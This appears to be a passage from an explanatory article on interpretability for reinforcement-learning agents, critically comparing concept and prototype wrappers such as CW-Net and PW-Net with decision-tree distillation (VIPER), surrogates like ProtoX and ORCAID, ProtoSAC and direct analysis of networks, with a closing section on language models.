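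The question also has a weakness similar to that of the racing scenes. The driver's belief was wrong in every situation, so someone who disagreed with every statement would have seemed to have an excellent mental model. Disagreeing doesn't show that a person knows the real cause or can predict what the car will do next. A person may doubt that the cone matters without knowing whether the car will stop when the cone is gone. The researchers could easily have asked this, since they already knew the answer from their own test.

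Kenny and colleagues also dropped one question afterwards. The effect is so large and consistent across the three situations that dropping the question is unlikely to have created it, but it may have changed the effect's size. This matters when comparing the number with later studies.

### Predicting drives in Las Vegas

In the study published in *Nature* in September 2026, people had to predict what a car would do, which addresses one of the main objections to the preprint. According to MIT News, the researchers ran larger online simulation studies with real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict the vehicle's behaviour.

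*MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, an article in the AI newsletter The Rundown, describes an online study of nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another study measured situational awareness, or knowing what is happening around the car and what is likely to happen next. It compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering among 99 people who had passed attention checks. The researchers reported that people made better predictions with the concept explanations, including during surprising events.

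Speed and steering make a much better comparison than a generic explanation because they are relevant to the task. Anyone can tell from a car's speed that it is slowing down and will probably stop, so concept scores have to add information beyond that to do better. This comparison is the best test in the CW-Net studies of whether the concepts are useful to people.

The recordings limit the conclusion, though, because participants were predicting a human's driving, in clips the researchers had chosen for their resemblance to the planner's odd behaviour. The researchers may have used a human driver because an experimental planner with known gaps is a poor choice for public roads, but the clips were not a representative sample of the scores in traffic.

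As an extreme example, suppose the scores matched the car's movements in only one clip out of ten, and the researchers showed participants only clips from that tenth. The participants would learn to trust the scores and would predict well. A driver who relied on the same scores in ordinary traffic would be misled most of the time. The true share of matching clips may be far higher, but a study that selects clips by their match can't measure it. The result does support the claim that people can learn to read concept scores and use them to anticipate the car's movements when the two match.

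### Would better predictions prevent accidents?

None of these studies measured accidents, and nobody has shown that a wrapper reduces them. Kenny and colleagues write in the preprint that a better mental model ultimately leads to safer driving, but their experiments measured only the driver's beliefs and, for the cyclist, the driver's speed. MIT News describes greater safety as a long-term possibility, and The Rundown states that an effect on crashes has not been established.

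A correct prediction prevents an accident only if the driver makes it early enough to act. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in two seconds, and a driver who spends that time working out what "close to another vehicle: 72%" means is also looking away from the road. According to The Rundown, the researchers acknowledge on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. They call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner. The online participants had no traffic to watch, so their results can't show whether the explanations would still help drivers predict the car on the road.

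Drivers may also take over when they shouldn't. Braking hard because of a false alarm can cause a collision with the car behind, and CW-Net's classifier raised many false alarms in the preprint. Tomov also mentions that a robotaxi passenger might want to know why the car stopped, but that passenger may have no way to take over. The explanation could help the passenger understand or feel reassured, but it would not prevent an accident.

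Researchers understandably measure predictions instead of accidents, because measuring accidents directly would take many test drives. Suppose one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash and the explanations halve that rate. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level would need about 47,000 drives with the explanations and another 47,000 without them.

As a middle course, researchers could use a driving simulator with known faults built into the planner. They could randomly assign drivers to see concept scores, speed and steering information, or concept scores from the wrong scene. They could then record when each driver takes over, as in the Pong study, and count both unnecessary and late takeovers.

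## Wrappers compared with surrogates and agents trained to be interpretable

Instead of wrapping a neural agent it doesn't trust, a team could replace the agent with a decision tree, describe it with a simpler model, train a new agent that is interpretable from the start, or study the existing agent's internals without changing it. The choice depends partly on whether the black box is worth keeping. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that black boxes usually aren't worth keeping for high-stakes decisions.

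### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin objects to training one model to explain another's decisions. The explaining model cannot be entirely faithful, because if it computed exactly what the original computes, it would be a readable replacement for it. An explaining model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its users don't know which cases those are.

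A surrogate that matches a model's outputs doesn't necessarily show the reasons for them. Rudin imagines a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a rule based on race could imitate the program fairly well. A judge who took that rule for an explanation would wrongly believe that the program uses race.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, calling it a myth that a model must give up interpretability to be accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed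 dataset. Interpretable models exposed problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

She also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. Limited data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied set of them probably contains a simple one, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular task.

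Most of Rudin's examples involve tables of meaningful features and one prediction at a time, whereas an agent may have to act on pictures many times in a row. Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports her, though. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Rudin and two co-authors that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally, but objects that people can't necessarily understand a policy just because it is a tree.

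For images, Rudin recommends a design that closely resembles PW-Net. She is a co-author of ProtoPNet, the bird classifier, and considers its explanations genuine because the similarity scores determine the prediction. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. Her position therefore allows developers to start from a black-box network. ProtoPNet then retrains that network's early layers, whereas a wrapper freezes them.

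A wrapper that chooses the actions itself avoids Rudin's main objection, because no second model explains the first. The objection still applies if someone uses the wrapper to explain the original agent. In Pong, PW-Net picks the same move as the original agent 89% of the time, almost exactly the rate in Rudin's example.

### Why readable agents are hard to build

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more work to build. Finding the best small model is often a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable in it.

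In reinforcement learning, training an interpretable policy directly can fail even when a simple solution exists. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example from cart-pole, a standard test task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A decision tree trained directly with an older method scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. A tree trained to copy a neural network scored the full 200 with a single test and two outcomes. The paper builds on the idea that neural networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. A black box can therefore be useful for training an interpretable policy, even if it is discarded afterward.

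Trees are also hard to interpret when their inputs are raw pixels. A driver can understand the test "speed is above 40" but not "pixel 14,203 is above 0.5", so someone has to choose named features beforehand, and the tree can't use anything they leave out. CW-Net's fixed list of concepts has the same limitation.

Kohler and colleagues tested how well small, readable policies perform by making about 40,000 of them as copies of trained neural networks. The copies were weighted sums, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several features) and very small neural networks. They almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. None could solve *Seaquest*, a submarine game, even though their input was 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. No form was best on every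 task.

The simplest copies are completely readable. One of them plays *Mountain Car*, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. It computes three numbers from the car's position *x* and velocity *v*:

push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575

no push: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63

push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest number. When it is at *x* = −0.5 and moving right at 0.03, the numbers are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. When it is moving left at the same position and speed, they are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. A reader can work out by hand that the car pushes in the direction it is already moving.

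### Trees that take over the driving

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, turns a trained network into a decision tree over several rounds. The first tree learns from recordings of the network's play. In later rounds, the tree plays and the network labels the states the tree reaches, which is the remedy described earlier for accumulating errors. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

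VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake costs most. It samples each state with a probability proportional to

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the network's expected return from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected return if it takes action *a* first. The minimum is over all actions. Suppose the expected return in Pong is 5 points. If the ball is far away, the worst move might lower this to 4.9, so the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move loses a point, so the weight is 1. The tree is then trained on the second state ten times as often.

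With this weighting, VIPER produced a Pong tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21. Without it, a tree needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's tree took as input a short list of quantities, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than pixels. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Another advantage of a tree is that a computer can prove things about it. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could change before the policy changed its move. The calculation took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network with the same inputs, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

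Bastani and colleagues also tested a 31-node tree on a toy version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in 50 trial games, but a solver (a program that searches for counterexamples) found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the revised tree never loses.

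Copying the agent into a tree had introduced the fault, and the eventual proof applied only to the tree. A wrapper can also introduce faults. Because it keeps the neural encoder, proving anything about the wrapped agent is likely to be about as hard as proving it about the original.

### VIPER's poor scores in 2026

Vamshi and Yang included VIPER in their comparison of wrappers. VIPER scored −92 in Bipedal Walker, where the original agent scored 312, and −423 in Lunar Lander, where the original scored 215. They give no VIPER score for the racing game or Pong, whose agents see pixels. They also omit Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, because VIPER did not produce meaningful policies there in early trials.

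These scores probably result more from the particular VIPER setup than from the use of decision trees. Kohler and colleagues found that their copies almost always matched the network on simple control tasks, including Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Acrobot. Small neural networks did best on these tasks, so a tree may be a poor choice for Lunar Lander, but this hardly explains a score of −423. Vamshi and Yang attribute VIPER's failure in Acrobot to high dimensionality, yet Acrobot's state has only six numbers, fewer than Lunar Lander's eight.

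According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), trees that copy an expert perform poorly when a tree can't approximate that expert well. Performance also depends on tree size. In Pong, a VIPER tree needed 31 nodes to reach a score of 0 and 127 to reach 20. Anyone comparing wrappers with trees should therefore try several tree sizes and report the best.

Size also affects how easy a policy is to read. A 769-node tree contains 384 tests, but Bastani and colleagues allowed at most 16 levels, so each decision uses no more than 16 of them. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following one decision and reading the whole policy. They translate each policy into a program without loops, then measure the program's length and how long it takes to choose one action. A wrapped agent would score worse than the original on both measures, since PW-Net's projections hold far more weights than the layer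 they replace.

### Surrogates that describe the agent

Some surrogates leave the agent in control. *ProtoX* learns from 30,000 recorded decisions and needs no access to the agent's weights or to the game. Its encoder first learns to place frames close together if they occur at nearly the same time and receive the same action. A further layer then allows scenes to move closer together if they look different but call for the same action. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, a pipe and a hole both call for a jump.

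ProtoX chose the same action as the agent in 93% to 96% of 10,000 test states per game. Agreement was lower at most of the moments when the agent changed its action, such as 84% in Pong, and a person is most likely to ask about these moments. With features extracted by hand and at most ten levels, VIPER trees agreed with the agent in only 45% of Pong states and 31% of Seaquest states. The Pong figure is compatible with VIPER's perfect score in the earlier study because that study used a different agent, and because Pong's duplicate moves let a tree disagree often and still play well.

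The ProtoX paper also tests the method on a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal scene to a frame from the start of the level, and a map of the important pixels highlighted mainly sky. The paper concludes that the agent failed because it looked only at the sky. But the map describes ProtoX's encoder, which was never part of the agent. ProtoX can imitate an agent that never jumps with little need to distinguish an enemy from an empty road, so the map would probably look much the same even if the agent's own network detected the enemy. A wrapper would provide better evidence because it uses the agent's encoder.

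Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, build trees and regression formulas on 16 features from an image-processing network. SILVER, an earlier method for simple two-action games, uses Shapley values, which divide credit for a decision among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others. Qian and Zhao group the recorded states of *Ms. Pac-Man* by their Shapley values, with one group for each of the nine actions. They then find a point on the border between each pair of groups and label it with the action the original agent chooses there. This gives 36 labelled points, an average of four per action.

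The resulting tree is easy to follow but hard to understand. One path tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695, and ends at action 7, but nobody has established what these features represent.

This affects Qian and Zhao's user study as well. In one task, participants used the tree or formula to work out the agent's next action, which a person can do correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what is happening in the game. In the other, they watched clips of the original agent and the surrogate playing and rated how much they trusted each. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but neither task shows whether people can predict the agent's actions without the tree in front of them, or whether they trust the agent only when it deserves trust.

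*ReShap*, a related method by Qian, Zhao and a colleague, uses all the states from 1,000 episodes instead of 36 border points. Its trees, which can also play the game, generally did better than its regression formulas. One of the *Ms. Pac-Man* agents in the study took the same action throughout its recordings, so a tree with no tests could copy it perfectly. High fidelity therefore means little unless the agent's behaviour varies. ReShap also uses a language model to describe the surrogates in ordinary sentences. Errors can enter both when the surrogate imitates the network and when the language model describes the surrogate.

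ORCAID (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), designed for continuous actions, produces rules over the quantities in the state. Each rule tests a weighted sum, for example whether 0.6 × speed + 0.8 × sharpness of the bend is above 1, and then uses another weighted sum to compute the action. An ordinary tree, which tests one quantity at a time, would need many small steps to approximate the slanted boundary that such a test draws. On nine control tasks, ORCAID matched the original agents more closely than rival methods and used smaller models. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to improve the original agents.

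ORCAID's training data include states made by adding random noise to those the agent visited, and the original network supplies the action for each. Wrapper developers could easily do the same with embeddings, because the agent's old last layer gives an action for any embedding. Adding such examples might prevent the failure described earlier, in which a wrapped car drives almost straight in an unusual state where the original would steer hard. The noisy embeddings might not correspond to any real picture, though, so developers would still have to test the wrapped agent in unfamiliar scenes.

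### Prototypes from the start

*This State Looks Like That*, the paper that presents ProtoSAC, argues that methods that depend on a pretrained black box are typically restricted to a fixed set of moves, which limits their scalability and interpretability. ProtoSAC instead builds prototypes into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard training algorithm for continuous actions. For example, if one prototype suggests steering at −0.8 and another at +0.6, and the current state gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the weighted average command is 0.25.

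Many surrogates can only handle a fixed set of moves, but PW-Net can steer a racing car with continuous controls. A wrapper still depends on the agent it explains, and can only be as good as the encoder it inherits. ProtoSAC matched the performance of ordinary SAC on eight continuous control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft.

This result contrasts with that of PW-Net\*, the wrapper that learns its prototypes during training and drives badly. ProtoSAC may succeed because its prototypes and the rest of the agent learn together from reward, whereas PW-Net\* has to fit its prototypes to a frozen encoder trained without them. If so, learning prototypes does not in itself cause bad driving, and developers who can train an agent from scratch have less reason to choose examples by hand.

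ProtoSAC doesn't help a company that wants to understand an agent already on the road, because retraining with prototypes produces a different agent, which may earn the same return but make different mistakes. People still have to interpret ProtoSAC's prototypes, because the similarity scores depend on what the network has learned to treat as alike.

### Studying the agent without changing it

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend studying the trained network itself. A researcher might train a small classifier on the network's activations to test whether they encode a concept, trace which components produce a decision, or change some activations and observe what the agent does. One technique, activation steering, has made an agent favour different goals.

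The analysis leaves the agent unchanged, so nothing is lost in imitation. It also covers the layers that a wrapper leaves opaque. In CW-Net's planner, for example, researchers could look for information about cyclists at several depths of the network and find where it disappears.

Poupart and colleagues argue that readable designs often sacrifice performance and miss behaviour that emerges during training, though they present this as a position, not an experimental result. They acknowledge that some methods in their own approach create illusions of understanding, that many of its measures have little predictive power, and that no correct explanation exists to compare them with. The output of their analysis also doesn't determine the agent's action, so it lacks the one guarantee that a wrapper provides.

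They suggest that hybrids may be necessary and give a technique called Wrapper Boxes as an example. Wrappers and direct analysis would work well together, since a wrapper makes the final step readable and direct analysis can examine what goes into that step.

### What wrappers escape and what they inherit

| Approach | What a person can read | What remains of the original agent | Role | Main cost |
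|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net and CW-Net | similarities or concept scores | the encoder | replaces the last layer | examples or labels, and a short distillation |
| VIPER | the tests in a tree | nothing | replaces the agent | named features, and repeated play with the agent as teacher |
| ProtoX | matching example frames | nothing, it has its own encoder | describes the agent | 30,000 recorded decisions |
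| Qian and Zhao's method, and ReShap | tests or sums over unnamed features | an image-processing network | describes the agent, but can also play | 1,000 recorded episodes and Shapley calculations |
| ORCAID | rules over the quantities in the state | nothing | describes the agent, but can also play | queries to the agent, and a state made of meaningful quantities |
| ProtoSAC | similarities to learned prototypes | there is no original | is the agent | full training |
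| Direct study | whatever the analysis finds | everything | describes the agent | expert work on each agent |

Wrappers avoid full training and the worst problem of surrogates, which is that the explanation and the decision come from separate models. But they still have smaller versions of both approaches' problems, because the encoder is still a black box that people can only explain afterwards, and the wrapper still needs a source of examples or concepts.

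A frozen encoder also limits repairs. CW-Net's two new layers could not make up for the cyclist information missing from the planner's inputs. A wrapper can help developers find such a fault, but they then have to retrain the part the wrapper was supposed to preserve. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their toy Pong player by adding a test to its decision tree, and in Rudin's grid project, readable models led to better data and then to better models.

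Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes be required to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Wrapper research would benefit from this rule. In four of the six games that Vamshi and Yang used, the state is a list of physical quantities, which suits trees and weighted sums. If a small tree performs as well as the network in Lunar Lander, there is no need to keep the network and wrap it.

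The case for wrappers is stronger in the racing game, where the input is pixels, and in a self-driving car. CW-Net's planner receives a structured description of the scene, which a tree could in principle take as input. But 40 road users with five numbers each would already make 200 numbers, and 180 were too many for every small policy in *Seaquest*. Kohler and colleagues found that the size of the state was by far the best predictor of how quickly a good readable policy could run. The number of actions mattered little, but their games had at most 18.

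### Language models and very large sets of actions

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word piece, so its action set is its vocabulary. Vamshi and Yang cite Proto-LM (Xie et al., 2023) as a method that builds prototype-based reasoning directly into large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes these models' opacity to their training objective, which suggests changing the training instead of adding a layer afterwards.

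The difficulty depends on the model's task. A layer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative has two actions, fewer than Pong, while a layer that writes the reviews may have 50,000.

Prototypes suit a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces badly, even without the billions of projection weights that PW-Net would need. A right turn has a typical example, but the word "the" follows so many kinds of text that one stored passage cannot represent them all. Ten passages per word piece would make 500,000 examples. An explanation would also have to account for the words that the model almost chose. If the model writes "large" instead of "big", the prototypes for the two words may be nearly identical passages, and the choice depends on a small difference between their scores.

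If the final stage sees only ten yes-or-no concepts and picks the highest-scoring word, it can pick at most 1,024 different words, because the concepts have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Reaching all 50,000 words takes at least 16 concepts, and even then almost every word would need its own combination, so the concepts would work as a numbering system rather than a description of the text. Meaningful concepts overlap, so a writing model would need many more of them. Graded scores could get round the limit with fewer concepts, but only by carrying information in small differences, which is how leakage happens.

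Poupart and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study language models. These networks re-express a model's internal numbers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the features are interpretable and could give a wrapper far more concepts than people would think of themselves, although someone would have to name the features and check the names.

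Developers could also wrap a different decision, such as a travel assistant's choice between searching for flights, asking the user a question and paying. The wrapper would then have three actions instead of 50,000, and a person could supervise it using examples of when to pay and when to ask. It would explain why the assistant decided to pay, but not how it wrote the message that followed.
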